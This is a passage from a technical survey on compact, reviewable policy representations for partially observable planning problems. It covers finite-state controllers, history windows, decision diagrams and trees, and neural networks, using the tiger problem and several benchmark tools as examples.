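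Later work has not removed this trade-off. *Incremental Policy Iteration with Guaranteed Escape from Local Optima in POMDP Planning* reports that exhaustive search does not scale to larger problems and that local search gets stuck, and it presents a method that solves all the common test problems on which local search fails. Hudák and colleagues write that current planners that work from the model must either unfold a very large space of beliefs or explore a very large space of controllers. Their program, Lexpop, gets its controllers by imitating a trained neural network. A model checker, which analyses every state of a system, then computes each controller's exact value. To find the model in which a controller does worst, they use the synthesis tool PAYNT, which can search a whole family of Markov chains without building each one separately. They report better results than existing solvers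 on problems with many states.

Their controllers also differ slightly in that the action depends on the latest observation as well as the memory state, which saves memory. The tiger problem then needs four memory states instead of five, because the agent can open a door as soon as it hears the deciding sound, without first moving to a state that represents a lead of two.

Controllers are also useful when several agents act together without sharing what they observe. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2026) stores each agent's policy as a controller and improves one agent at a time while the others stay fixed. The agent being improved faces an ordinary POMDP, because the other agents' memory states can be treated as part of the hidden state of the world. The method stops when no agent can gain by changing its own controller,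 although changing several controllers together might still help. The test problems have up to millions of states and thousands of observations per agent, and in all of them each action has one result and each state gives one observation.

### What a small controller cannot do

A memoryless policy chooses each action from the latest observation alone. In the tiger problem, the best such policy is to listen for ever, because opening a door on the strength of one sound has a negative average payoff. At $\beta = 0.95$, this policy is worth −20, compared with 19.4 for the five-state controller.

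Cassandra and colleagues point out that the best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy of any kind. Finding the best memoryless policy is also NP-hard, as Littman proved in 1994. With five actions and 100 observations, there are $5^{100}$, or about $10^{70}$, candidates.

Meuleau and colleagues extend the proof to controllers of any fixed size. They combine the world state and memory state into the state of a larger POMDP in which the agent observes only its memory state. A controller for the original problem is then a memoryless policy for the larger one. So a planner that limits the size of the controller to suit a reviewer may have to settle for one that is not the best of its size, usually with no way to measure how far it falls short of the best.

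Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues note in *Stochastic Shortest Path with Energy Constraints in POMDPs* (2016) that a policy that reaches a target with probability 1 may require a controller whose size is exponential in the size of the POMDP. To be certain of reaching the target, the agent may have to keep track of which set of states it could be in, and there are exponentially many such sets. If the best behaviour requires counting without limit, no finite controller is optimal. Hansen's method can still find a controller as close to optimal as the designer wants, but a closer one may need more memory states.

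Brázdil and colleagues also question how readable controllers are. A memory state stands for all the histories that lead to it. In the tiger controller, each state has an obvious name, such as "left leads by one". But a program that produces a controller with 300 memory states only numbers them, so a reader has to work out what the agent knows in state 217 by tracing the paths that lead there. The researchers also found that controllers can store unnecessary detail about quantities such as remaining energy. They care about readability because a policy can be correct for its model and still behave unreasonably on a real device if the model is wrong or the stated goal is too weak. An engineer who understands the policy can notice this and correct the model.

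### Windows of recent history

Another way to limit memory is to keep only the last few steps. With three actions and two observations, each step has six possible action-observation pairs, so a table with an action for every possible five-step window has $6^5 = 7{,}776$ entries, however long the run is.

A window is a controller whose memory states are the possible windows. Meuleau and colleagues observe that a general controller can remember events from arbitrarily long ago, as long as it does not have to remember many of them. A window of five steps loses everything older. In the tiger problem, if the sounds since the last door opened are left, right, left, right, left, left, then left leads by two and the agent should open the right door. If they are instead right, left, right, left, right, left, left, then left leads by only one and the agent should listen again. The last five sounds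 are the same in both cases, so no table for five-step windows can be right in both. The five-state controller is right in both and is 1,500 times smaller than such a table.

The loss from this window is small because long ties are rare. The first four sounds leave the two sides tied in only 6.5% of cases. In other problems, a short window loses information the plan needs. If a robot reads the code for a door once and needs it 100 steps later, a window of 99 steps is no better than having no memory.

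### When old information fades

Golowich and colleagues prove that a short window is enough if the observations at every step are informative about the state. They measure this with a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Write $\mathbb{O}^\top b$ for the probabilities of the different observations when the belief is $b$. A POMDP is $\gamma$-observable if, at every step and for every two beliefs $b$ and $b'$,

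$$\left\| \mathbb{O}^\top b - \mathbb{O}^\top b' \right\|_1 \;\ge\; \gamma \left\| b - b' \right\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences. Two beliefs that are far apart must therefore predict clearly different observations.

Listening in the tiger problem has $\gamma = 0.7$. For example, suppose one belief gives the tiger a probability of 0.5 of being on the left, and another gives 0.85. The beliefs differ by 0.35 for each side, or 0.70 in total. The probability of hearing the tiger on the left is 0.5 under the first belief and 0.745 under the second, so the sound probabilities differ by 0.49 in total, which is 0.7 times 0.70. A sensor that always reports the true state has $\gamma = 1$, and one whose reports don't depend on the state has $\gamma = 0$. Golowich and colleagues give the example of a sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise,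 which has $\gamma = 1/2$.

An old belief matters less as informative observations accumulate, because the new evidence outweighs it. Suppose that one agent's first sound came from the left and another's from the right, so their beliefs that the tiger is on the left are 0.85 and 0.15. Both then hear the same further sounds, with three more from the left than from the right, and their beliefs become 0.999 and 0.970. After two more sounds from the left, their beliefs differ by less than 0.001. An agent that had forgotten its first sound would act the same way. If the hidden state changes over time, old information also loses value because it describes a state that no longer holds.

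The further sounds could also cancel out, which would leave the beliefs as far apart as before. This becomes less likely with every step but never impossible, so the theorem concerns averages. It compares the true belief $b_t$ with the belief $b'_t$ of an agent that knows only the last $t$ steps and starts from equal probabilities for all $S$ states:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\| b_t - b'_t \|_1 \le (1-\gamma^4)^t\, S.$$

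The right-hand side shrinks by a constant factor with each step. Earlier work showed only that the error falls polynomially. A window based on that result would have to grow polynomially with the horizon, which would make the table's size exponential. With two states and $\gamma = 0.7$, the bound guarantees an average difference below 0.01 after 20 steps. With 100 states and $\gamma = 1/2$, the same guarantee takes 143 steps, and doubling the number of states to 200 adds only 11 more.

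Since a window of that length determines the belief well enough, a planner can look for the best policy among those that use only the window. For horizon $H$, with $A$ actions and $O$ observations, Golowich and colleagues' algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in time

$$H\,(OA)^{\,C \log(SH/\varepsilon)/\gamma^4},$$

where $C$ is a constant. For a fixed $\gamma$ this is quasi-polynomial, because the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. The policy it finds has a description of quasi-polynomial length, which is exactly what POMDPs in general lack if the exponential hierarchy does not collapse.

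The assumption restricts only the sensors, so actions can have any effects. Golowich and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a designer often can't change how the world behaves but can install better sensors. Other proofs that a short memory is enough assume that the transitions mix the states quickly whatever the agent does, so that the past stops mattering on its own.

A polynomial-time algorithm is probably out of reach even for sensors of this kind. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm can find near-optimal policies for all $\gamma$-observable POMDPs in time

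$$(SAHO)^{\,o(\log(SAHO/\varepsilon)/\gamma)},$$

where the $o$ means an exponent that grows more slowly than the expression in brackets. So the logarithm in the exponent has to stay. The two results leave a gap in how the time depends on $\gamma$, since the algorithm's exponent contains $1/\gamma^4$ and the lower bound's contains $1/\gamma$. The lower bound also concerns the time needed to find a policy and does not exclude a shorter description of it.

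Requiring only that any two states have different observation probabilities is not enough. Suppose a sensor always reports "left" in one state, always reports "right" in another, and reports either with equal probability in a third. Any two of these states are easy to tell apart over time if the state stays the same. But an agent that considers the first two states equally likely predicts the next observation with the same probabilities as an agent that is certain of the third, so $\gamma = 0$. Golowich and colleagues show that planning under this weaker condition takes exponential time in the worst case, again assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

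The full condition can hold only if there are at least as many observations as states, so a problem with 100 states needs at least 100 observations. It fails for the office robot that can't tell two corridors apart and for the row of four squares, where the agent sees only whether it is at the goal. With 100 observations and five actions, a table for windows of five steps has $500^5$, or about 31 trillion, entries, and one for the 143 steps that the bound guarantees when $\gamma = 1/2$ has about $10^{386}$. The theorem gives a favorable bound on how fast plans grow, but the tables it provides are too large for a reviewer to read.

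## Decision diagrams and decision trees

Large policy tables often repeat entries. A decision diagram stores each repeated part once, so it can be far smaller than the table and still give the same action in every state. Planners use diagrams mainly to save memory and time. Researchers who want people to read a policy usually prefer decision trees, which cannot share repeated parts but allow tests closer to the way people state a rule.

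### From a table to a diagram

Suppose a robot has three sensors that each report whether there is an obstacle ahead. The robot stops if at least two of them report one, and otherwise drives on:

| Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | drive on |
| no | no | yes | drive on |
| no | yes | no | drive on |
| no | yes | yes | stop |
| yes | no | no | drive on |
| yes | no | yes | stop |
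| yes | yes | no | stop |
| yes | yes | yes | stop |

A tree for this policy tests sensor 1, then sensor 2, then sensor 3. It has seven tests and eight actions, or 15 nodes. A program can shrink it in three steps:

1. Keep one copy of "stop" and one of "drive on", and lead every branch to one of them. This leaves nine nodes.
2. Remove every test whose two answers lead to the same place. When the first two sensors agree, the third makes no difference, so two of the four tests of sensor 3 disappear. This leaves seven nodes.
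3. Merge tests that ask the same question and lead to the same places. Both remaining tests of sensor 3 mean "stop if yes, drive on if no", so one is enough. This leaves six nodes.

The result is a binary decision diagram, with four tests and two actions:

| Test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| A (start): sensor 1 | go to B | go to C |
| B: sensor 2 | stop | go to D |
| C: sensor 2 | go to D | drive on |
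| D: sensor 3 | stop | drive on |

The saving grows with the number of sensors. With 21 sensors and a majority of 11, the table has 2,097,152 rows and the diagram has 121 tests. Only the numbers of "yes" and "no" reports so far matter, so paths with the same two numbers can meet in one node.

If a program builds diagrams that test the variables in the same order on every path, and merges everything it can, each policy has exactly one diagram for that order. The program can therefore check whether two versions of a policy are identical by comparing their diagrams. If they differ, it can compute a diagram of the states where they choose different actions, and this diagram may be much shorter than either policy.

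### The order of the tests

The size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order of the variables. Suppose a building has $n$ rooms, each with a heat sensor and a smoke sensor, and the agent should raise the alarm if some room is both hot and smoky. If the diagram tests the sensors room by room, it needs two tests per room, because a room that is not both hot and smoky no longer matters once both its sensors have reported. If the diagram tests all the heat sensors first, it has to keep track of exactly which rooms are hot until it gets to the smoke sensors. There are $2^n$ possible sets of hot rooms, and the diagram needs $2^{n+1}-2$ tests:

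| Rooms | Tests, room by room | Tests, all heat sensors first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 14 |
| 10 | 20 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 40 | 2,097,150 |

Both columns show the same policy with different variable orders. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so programs rely on rules of thumb. The choice of variables also matters, as it did in Böck's Connect Four table.

Some functions have diagrams of exponential size in every variable order, and Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that the middle digit of the product of two binary numbers is one of them. Allender and colleagues' theorem on fully observed problems also covers diagrams, because an agent can follow a diagram quickly.

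### Planning directly on diagrams

A planner gains little from compressing the table if it must first fill in every entry. In *SPUDD* (short for "stochastic planning using decision diagrams"), Hoey and colleagues present a planner of the same name that avoids this for Markov decision processes, the fully observed counterpart of POMDPs. It stores rewards, transition probabilities and the value of each state in algebraic decision diagrams, which end in numbers instead of yes or no.

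To plan one step further ahead, the planner computes the reward plus the average value of the next state for each action and takes the highest result. SPUDD does these sums on whole diagrams. To add two diagrams, a program moves down both together from the top, creating at most one node for each pair of nodes it meets. The amount of computation therefore depends on the size of the diagrams and not on the number of states, as *Symbolic Generalization for On-line Planning* points out. States with the same value are grouped without the planner listing them.

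The office robot that Boutilier and colleagues use as an example shows how the groups arise. Its state consists of its location (five places), the tidiness of a lab (five levels) and four yes-or-no features: whether mail is waiting, whether the robot has mail, whether someone wants coffee and whether the robot has coffee. This makes 400 states. Suppose that delivering requested coffee to the office earns 10, delivering mail earns 5, and actions never fail. With one step left, there are only three groups:

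- If the robot is in the office with coffee that someone wants, the value is 10. This covers 20 states.
- If the robot is in the office with mail but cannot deliver requested coffee, the value is 5. This covers 30 states.
- In the other 350 states, the value is 0.

Four tests are enough to tell these groups apart. With two steps left, the robot could deliver both items, or arrive from a neighbouring room and deliver one. This gives four values, and the diagram needs eight tests. With more steps left, it also matters whether mail is waiting, so the groups become smaller. The tidiness of the lab never matters, because this example gives no reward for it.

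Compression in a decision diagram depends on many states having the same value, and even in a simple problem they may not. If a robot has ten packages to deliver, worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, all 1,024 combinations of delivered packages have different totals, and the diagram needs a separate ending for each. If the packages are all worth the same, only the number delivered matters, and 55 tests with 11 endings are enough. A planner can also merge values that are close together, which introduces some error. The reviewer needs only the diagram of the policy, which may be much smaller than the diagram of the values.

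Planners for POMDPs can use diagrams in the same way. Each policy tree has a value in every hidden state, and a diagram can store these values. If the tiger problem included ten more yes-or-no facts that make no difference, it would have 2,048 states, but the diagram for any policy tree would still need only one test, whether the tiger is on the left. Diagrams help with the growth that comes from the number of states, but they do not reduce the number of trees the planner has to compare or the number of branches in each, which grow with the number of observations.

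When a plan has to be sure to succeed, a binary decision diagram can store the set of possible states as a series of yes-or-no tests that determine whether a given state belongs to the set. For the agent with 20 keys, at least one of which opens the door, the set has more than a million members, but the diagram has only 20 tests, starting with whether key 1 works, then, if it doesn't, whether key 2 works, and so on. If key 1 fails, the planner combines this diagram with one for "key 1 does not work", and the new set still takes only 20 tests. Because each set has only one diagram, the planner can also recognize immediately when two histories lead to the same belief state and merge their branches. But a counting argument like Ginsberg's shows that most sets of states have no small diagram.

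### Trees that people are meant to read

According to *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026), binary decision diagrams have two weaknesses for a human reader. All numbers must be encoded as binary digits, so a test such as "$x \le 2$", for a position between 0 and 7, becomes three tests on those digits. The diagram must also use the same order of variables everywhere, even if different questions matter in different situations. Predicate decision diagrams, a recent variant, partly address these weaknesses.

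A decision tree can compare numbers directly and use different tests in different branches. Because it cannot merge branches, it may be much larger than a decision diagram. To determine whether a majority of 21 sensors report an obstacle, a tree that tests one sensor at a time needs 705,431 tests, while a diagram needs 121. A tree that can test whether at least 11 sensors report an obstacle needs only one test. The size of a tree therefore depends on which tests, or predicates, the designer allows.

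Finding the smallest tree is NP-complete, so programs build trees step by step. A program starts with a table of states and actions. If all the states have the same action, the tree is a single node. Otherwise the program picks the predicate that best separates states with different actions, splits the table in two, and repeats the process on each part.

An earlier tool, dtControl 2, builds trees that reproduce a given policy in every state. Kinská and colleagues' new tool, dtControl2+ε, accepts a loss of up to ε compared with the best achievable value. In their main example, a robot on a hillside grid must reach a place in need of repair without hitting obstacles. Whichever way it moves, it has a 10% chance of sliding south instead. The tree from dtControl 2 has 33 nodes. The new tool reduces this to 21 with no loss of value, partly by leaving out the western edge of the grid, which the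 robot never visits under the optimal policy. If the probability of success may fall by 0.001, five nodes are enough for a policy that sends the robot up to the top edge, right to the far edge, then down.

The tool gets there in several stages:

1. A model checker computes the best achievable value and a policy that achieves it. For many states, the tool records several equally good actions, which gives it more freedom to group states.
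2. The tool drops states where the choice makes no difference, states the agent cannot reach, and states where even the worst choices would cost less than ε.
3. It builds a tree for the remaining states, which on average make up less than 1% of the model.
4. It prunes the tree. It tries replacing each lowest test with a single action, has the model checker evaluate each result, and keeps the replacement that costs least. It stops when any further replacement would cost more than ε.

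If the finished tree gives an action that is not available in some state, the agent picks one of the available actions at random.

Kinská and colleagues tested the tool on 38 benchmarks, most of which have between 40,000 and 500,000 states. With a margin of 0.01, it produced trees of at most 15 nodes on 30 benchmarks, and a single node was enough on 18. The number of benchmarks with trees of at most 15 nodes fell to 28 with a margin of one in a million, and to 15 with no margin. Without a margin, the tool gave no result on several benchmarks because the model checker's policy was not exactly optimal.

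They also compared it with three other tools:

| Tool | Result on the 38 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| dtControl 2 | always larger trees, on 12 benchmarks by a factor of more than 100 |
| dtNESt | never smaller trees; dtControl2+ε's were at most half the size on 23 benchmarks and less than a tenth on 10 |
| dtPaynt | solved only 15, and gave larger trees on 9 |

These are the developers' own figures, and they favour the new tool in two ways. Its results are the smallest trees from 12 settings, and dtNESt had to work without a margin, partly because it mostly crashed when allowed one and sometimes gave larger trees. Kinská and colleagues also ran a portfolio of three settings within dtNESt's 20-minute time limit, and report that the new tool still did better with few exceptions.

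Some of the largest reductions come from problems with almost nothing to decide. In one benchmark, ten processes pass tokens around until only one token is left. This outcome is certain whatever the scheduler does, and the new tool found no decision worth recording, while the earlier tools gave trees of 1,317 and 719 nodes. In another, dtControl 2 produced 171,373 nodes where one rule is enough. Knowing that a choice doesn't matter helps a reviewer, but these cases give little evidence of how far a policy shrinks when its choices do matter.

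### What the margin leaves out

The guarantee concerns the average result from the initial state of a Markov decision process. If $V$ is the best value and $V^{\mathcal{T}}$ the value of the tree, the tool ensures that

$$|V^{\mathcal{T}}(\bar s) - V(\bar s)| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\bar s$ is the initial state. If someone puts the robot down somewhere else on the hillside, the inequality says nothing about how well the five-node tree will do. It also assumes that the agent sees the state.

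Pruning mainly removes decisions for states that the agent rarely reaches, because errors there barely lower average performance. Suppose one run in 200 leads to a state in which the wrong action destroys the robot. Dropping the decision for that state lowers the probability of success by at most 0.005, so a margin of 0.01 would allow the decision to be pruned. Over 1,000 runs, this could destroy five robots. Even a small margin can be large compared with the best policy's risk of failure. If that policy fails once in 10,000 runs, a tree within 0.001 of its success probability may fail 11 times.

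ε limits the total loss but does not identify the missing cases. One benchmark models two stations that share a communication line and must send their messages as quickly as possible. With a margin of one in a million, the tree has five nodes, including a branch for collisions between messages. With a margin of 0.01, it has three nodes, and the collision branch is gone. Someone who saw only the smaller tree could not tell that the policy had treated collisions separately. A reviewer would find this out by comparing the trees for two margins, or by separately checking the small tree against each outcome they want to rule out.

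A small tree can also have tests that are hard to read. The tool takes some predicates from conditions in the model's source code and can also use linear inequalities in several variables. A three-node tree that tests whether $3x - 7y + 2z \le 4$ is short, but few people could say which situations it covers. Kinská and colleagues acknowledge that ease of understanding depends on the predicates as well as the size. For example, in problems that need memory, the tree may contain a test such as "automaton state ≤ 2". The memory states are numbered arbitrarily, and the numbers can change from run to run, so a reader learns almost nothing from the test.

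### Trees for hidden states

When the state is hidden, a tree can test the belief state instead. In Brázdil and colleagues' version of the tiger problem, the tree has five nodes. If the probability that the tiger is on the left is high enough, the agent opens the right door. If the probability that the tiger is on the right is high enough, the agent opens the left door. Otherwise, the agent listens.

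In the original problem, the best finite-state controller grows from 5 to 29 memory states as the agent's hearing gets worse, but such a tree keeps its five nodes and only its threshold changes. With a discount factor of 0.95, a threshold of 0.96 gives the same behaviour as the best controller at reliabilities of 85%, 75% and 65%, and a threshold of 0.94 does so at 55%. However, the agent has to update its belief after every observation, and the reviewer has to trust that computation.

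For larger problems, Brázdil and colleagues first compute a policy as a table over rounded belief states. They then simulate many runs, record each belief and the action taken, and train a tree on these records. Decisions that occur often in the runs have the most influence on the tree. There is no guarantee about the loss. The table shows their results for a robot that has to find its way through a maze on an 8-by-8 grid before its energy runs out:

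| Policy | Size | Average cost to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Table over belief states | 537 entries | 21.0 |
| Tree from the program RPart | 21 nodes | 26.4 |
| Tree from the program Weka | 5 nodes | 44.4 |
| Tree from the program Tree | 5 nodes | 52.7 |
| Random choice among allowed actions | – | 954.2 |

In the last five-node tree, the robot moves forward if it has at least three units of energy left. Otherwise it turns left if the probability that it is in row 7 is below one half, and right if not. The tree's cost is 2.5 times that of the full table but far lower than that of choosing at random. Brázdil and colleagues conclude that a small share of the decisions accounts for most of the performance.

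However, the tree is only part of the policy. An action is allowed only if the robot can still be certain of reaching the goal afterwards. When the tree gives an action that isn't allowed, the robot picks an allowed one at random, so it needs a separate record of the allowed actions for each set of states it might be in. The node counts do not include this record, which can be far larger than the tree. A reader of the five-node tree would not know how often the robot takes a different action from the one the tree gives.

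The results also varied. On a 5-by-5 maze, the smallest tested, none of the three programs produced a tree that ever reached the goal. On the largest of four rock-sampling problems, all three trees did slightly worse than choosing randomly among the allowed actions, with costs of 17.0 to 17.2 compared with 16.3.

*Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes a later method that leaves the policy unchanged. It starts from a finite-state controller in which each memory state has two tables, one for the action and one for the next memory state, and replaces each table with a decision tree that gives the same outputs. On one set of benchmarks, the trees for actions were on average 1.7 times smaller than the tables, and those for memory changes were 13.5 times smaller. On another set, the factors were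 1.66 and 5.54. The tables for memory changes shrink more because they have a row for each pair of successive observations, and most of those rows repeat. The number of memory states does not change, so a controller with 300 of them would need 600 trees.

Azeem and colleagues prefer trees to logical formulas because a tree has its most important tests near the top, so a reader can start with the common cases and turn to the rare ones later. They then examined whether their trees explained anything. In one case study, a rover has to cross a slippery 6-by-6 grid without running out of fuel. The controller's tables have 50 rows for actions and 555 for memory changes, and the trees for memory changes are more than 12 times smaller.

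In plain English, the rules for the first memory state are to go south, then east, then north to the wall, then west to the wall. These directions don't explain why the rover moves this way. The researchers had to work out for themselves that it circles so that it either reaches a refuelling station in the middle of the grid or returns to its starting corner to refuel. They report that every case study needed manual work of this kind, and that they could not find such explanations at all from the original tables.

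## Neural networks as compressed plans

A neural network stores a policy in a fixed set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It quickly computes an action for any history, however long. But it does not list an action for each history, so the only way to find out what the agent will do after a given series of observations is to run the network.

### How a network acts as a policy

A recurrent neural network has the same two parts as a finite-state controller, a memory update and an action rule. Its memory is a list of numbers $h$, the hidden state, instead of one of a few memory states. At each step the network computes

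$$h' = \eta_\theta(h, o), \qquad a = \delta_\theta(h'),$$

where $o$ is the latest observation and $\theta$ stands for the parameters.

In the tiger problem, one number is enough until the agent opens a door. It starts at 0, rises by 1.73 after a sound on the left and falls by 1.73 after a sound on the right. The agent opens the right door when the number is above 3, opens the left door when it is below −3, and otherwise listens. Because 1.73 is the logarithm of 0.85/0.15, the belief that the tiger is on the left is always $1/(1+e^{-h})$. After two sounds on the left, $h$ is 3.47 and the belief is 0.97. (To play on, the network also has to reset the number after a door opens, which takes a few more parameters.)

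Trained networks are much larger. The one that Hudák and colleagues use for POMDPs has a memory layer of 32 units and about 15,000 parameters, plus 64 for each number in its input. One of their test problems has about 158,000 observations, so a complete contingent plan for three steps could have 25 billion nodes, while the network handles runs of 600 steps.

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, keeps the history itself, up to some maximum length, and goes back over it at every step. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, write the core computation of a one-layer transformer as

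$$h_n = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\, e^{q_n \cdot k_i}}{\sum_{i=1}^n e^{q_n \cdot k_i}}.$$

Entry $i$ of the history contributes a value $v_i$, and its weight depends on how well its key $k_i$ matches the query $q_n$ of the latest entry. Suppose a sound on the left has value 1, a sound on the right has value −1, and all weights are equal. After left, right, left, left, the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the number of sounds, four, gives a lead of two for the left, so the agent should open the door on the right.

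A policy tree keeps its branches separate, so a person can change one node and leave the others alone. In a neural network, each parameter affects the action after a vast number of histories, so training that corrects one branch can alter others. A network also gives actions for histories that never came up in training, and nobody has chosen or checked those actions.

A recurrent network on a real computer is formally a finite-state controller, because the computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, note that a hidden state of $D$ numbers with $k$ bits each has at most $2^{kD}$ possible values. For 32 numbers of 32 bits, that is about $10^{308}$ memory states, far too many to write out.

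### Belief states inside networks

A reviewer could learn a lot from a network whose hidden state contained the belief state in a readable form. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks on several POMDPs and measured the mutual information between the hidden state and the belief, which is how much knowing the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the belief. It was high for the parts of the belief that matter for choosing actions, and networks that reproduced the belief better tended to have better policies. Information about irrelevant parts declined during training. The office robot from the earlier examples would learn to track the mail and lose track of how tidy the lab is. So the hidden state is not a full record of the belief, and high mutual information does not give a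 reviewer a way to read it.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) gives evidence of a more readable form. The researchers trained transformers on sequences from processes with hidden states. With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and for one such process the possible beliefs form a fractal. A linear projection of the numbers that the network passes from layer to layer closely reproduced this fractal. However, these networks only predicted symbols and did not choose actions. Recognising the fractal also requires knowing the true beliefs, which can only be computed with a model of the process.

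### How much smaller a transformer can be

Bergsträßer and colleagues treat a transformer as a device that answers yes or no to each string of symbols. A policy with two actions is such a device, with the history as the string and the action as the answer. They prove that for some families of rules, a transformer of polynomial size is enough, while every other description of certain kinds is far larger:

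| Other description | Smallest size, compared with the transformer |
|---|---|
| Formula in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events | exponentially larger |
| Recurrent neural network | exponentially larger |
| Finite automaton | doubly exponentially larger |

The proof uses the ability of a transformer to look up earlier entries by their content:

1. The strings describe a large table, row by row. Each cell consists of its column number in $n$ binary digits, a symbol and a separator. With $n = 4$, a row has 16 cells.
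2. At each separator, the transformer looks back to the previous one and checks that the column number has gone up by one, or has returned to zero at the start of a new row.
3. It also looks up the latest earlier cell with the same column number, which is the cell directly above, and checks that the two symbols fit together under a fixed list of rules.
4. The rules force each row to be the next step of a machine that counts through all the numbers with $2^n$ binary digits. A table that passes every check therefore has at least $2^{2^n}$ rows.

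No small finite automaton can accept only these strings. If an automaton had fewer states than the length of its shortest accepted string, it would visit some state twice while reading that string. Cutting out the part between the visits would give a shorter accepted string, which is a contradiction. For $n = 10$, the automaton therefore needs at least about $10^{308}$ states. A recurrent network needs at least $2^n$ bits of memory, which is 1,024 for $n = 10$ but more than a billion for $n = 30$.

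The gaps cannot be larger than this, because every transformer of this type has an equivalent formula that is at most exponentially larger and an equivalent automaton that is at most doubly exponentially larger. However, a two-state automaton can tell whether the number of symbols so far is even, while no transformer of this type, whatever its size, can do so for strings of every length.

These results concern unique hard attention, a simplified model in which each position looks up exactly one other entry instead of averaging over many. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the same question open for attention that averages. The rules in the proof are artificial, and nobody knows how often training finds such compact solutions. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that transformers are hard to train on automata tasks, so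 proofs of what they can express overestimate what they learn.

### The price in verification

A reviewer might ask whether any history would lead a network to take a forbidden action. For the transformers in these proofs, that question is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is the question of whether two of them always give the same answer. Both questions take only polynomial time for deterministic finite automata. They are harder for these transformers because the networks are so compact that the shortest history triggering the action can be doubly exponentially long. Agarwal and colleagues point out that even when the length of the run is limited, a tester who can only run the network may have to try a number of inputs proportional to all those up to the limit, and that number grows exponentially with length.

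Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, study how long test strings must be to distinguish any two different networks up to a given size. The required length depends on how the networks round their numbers. If the transformers round all numbers to a fixed precision, strings of exponential length are enough and, in the worst case, necessary.

No algorithm can compute such a limit for C-RASP, a small programming language that researchers use as a stand-in for transformers with less rounding. Its programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition and compare the counts. Yang and colleagues show that these programs can encode equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. Since no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution, none can decide for every program whether it accepts any string at all. This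 holds even for programs with only two levels of counting.

### Lexpop, from network to controller

Hudák and colleagues' program Lexpop avoids verifying a network by replacing it with a controller. It works in three stages:

1. It trains a recurrent network by reinforcement learning on 256 simulated runs at a time, adjusting the parameters so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The simulator uses the model, but the training method works only from the simulated runs.
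2. It records more than a million steps of the trained network's behaviour and builds a controller that makes the same choices as far as possible.
3. A model checker computes the controller's exact value.

The second stage can use either of two methods. One is Alergia, an existing algorithm that arranges the recorded runs in a tree, where runs that begin in the same way share a path. This tree is the part of the policy tree that the recorded runs covered. Alergia then merges nodes if the network behaved in statistically similar ways after them, and the merged nodes become memory states.

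Hudák and colleagues' own method, SIG, trains a second network, whose memory can take only a fixed number of values, to imitate the first. SIG then runs the second network once for each combination of memory value and observation, and writes the probabilities of the actions and of the next memory values into a table.

They tested Lexpop on seven problems against SAYNT, a solver that combines a search through belief states with a search through controllers. Each had about 30 minutes per problem. Higher values are better, and in the last three rows the value is the probability of reaching a target:

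| Problem | States | Observations | Network, simulated | Alergia controller (memory states) | SIG controller, three memory states | SAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 22 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 | 8.59 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | 2,700 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 | −36.91 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | 2,200 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 | −10.45 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | 3,700 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 | −16.12 |
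| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 21,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 158,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 889 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 | 0.40 |

The figures for Lexpop are averages over the middle half of ten training runs. Copying the network into three memory states lowered its value by 1% to 5%, and merging nodes lowered it by up to 10%. The controllers beat SAYNT on the five largest problems. On the biggest models, SAYNT mostly relied on an initial policy without memory and could not improve it.

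On rocks-16, the three-state controller copied the network closely, but the network itself performed poorly. The controller's cost is about a third higher than that of SAYNT's policy, so a small loss in copying does not show that a policy is close to the best available.

A controller with three memory states can still be hard to read, because its table has a row for each combination of memory state and observation. For maze-10, that is at most 66 rows, which a person could read in a few minutes. For evade-n17, it is up to 474,000 rows, and each row contains probabilities instead of a single action.

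### When the model is uncertain

To find a controller that does well in the worst case over a set of POMDPs, Lexpop adds the POMDP on which the current controller does worst to the training set after each round. When Hudák and colleagues added randomly chosen POMDPs instead in a drone problem, training became unstable and the controllers did much worse.

The SIG controllers were compared with RFPG, which improves a controller step by step using gradients computed through the whole model. RFPG did better on the two smallest problems, with 86 and 380 states. On the largest, with 262,000 states and 400 possible models, its average worst-case value was −2,114, compared with −87 for the SIG controllers. RFPG could use only one memory state there because more would have required too much computation.

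Copying lost more value in this setting. In a problem called avoid-large, the performance gap between the network and its controller grew as the network improved. To find the cause, Hudák and colleagues removed the memory limit from the copying network and let it store arbitrary numbers. It then performed as well as the original network, so the lost value came from the memory limit, not from poor imitation.

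### Why the guarantee covers only the copy

The model checker computes an exact value for the controller, but Hudák and colleagues can only estimate the network's value, usually from more than 2,000 simulated runs. The controller can also differ from the network in situations that the recording did not cover.

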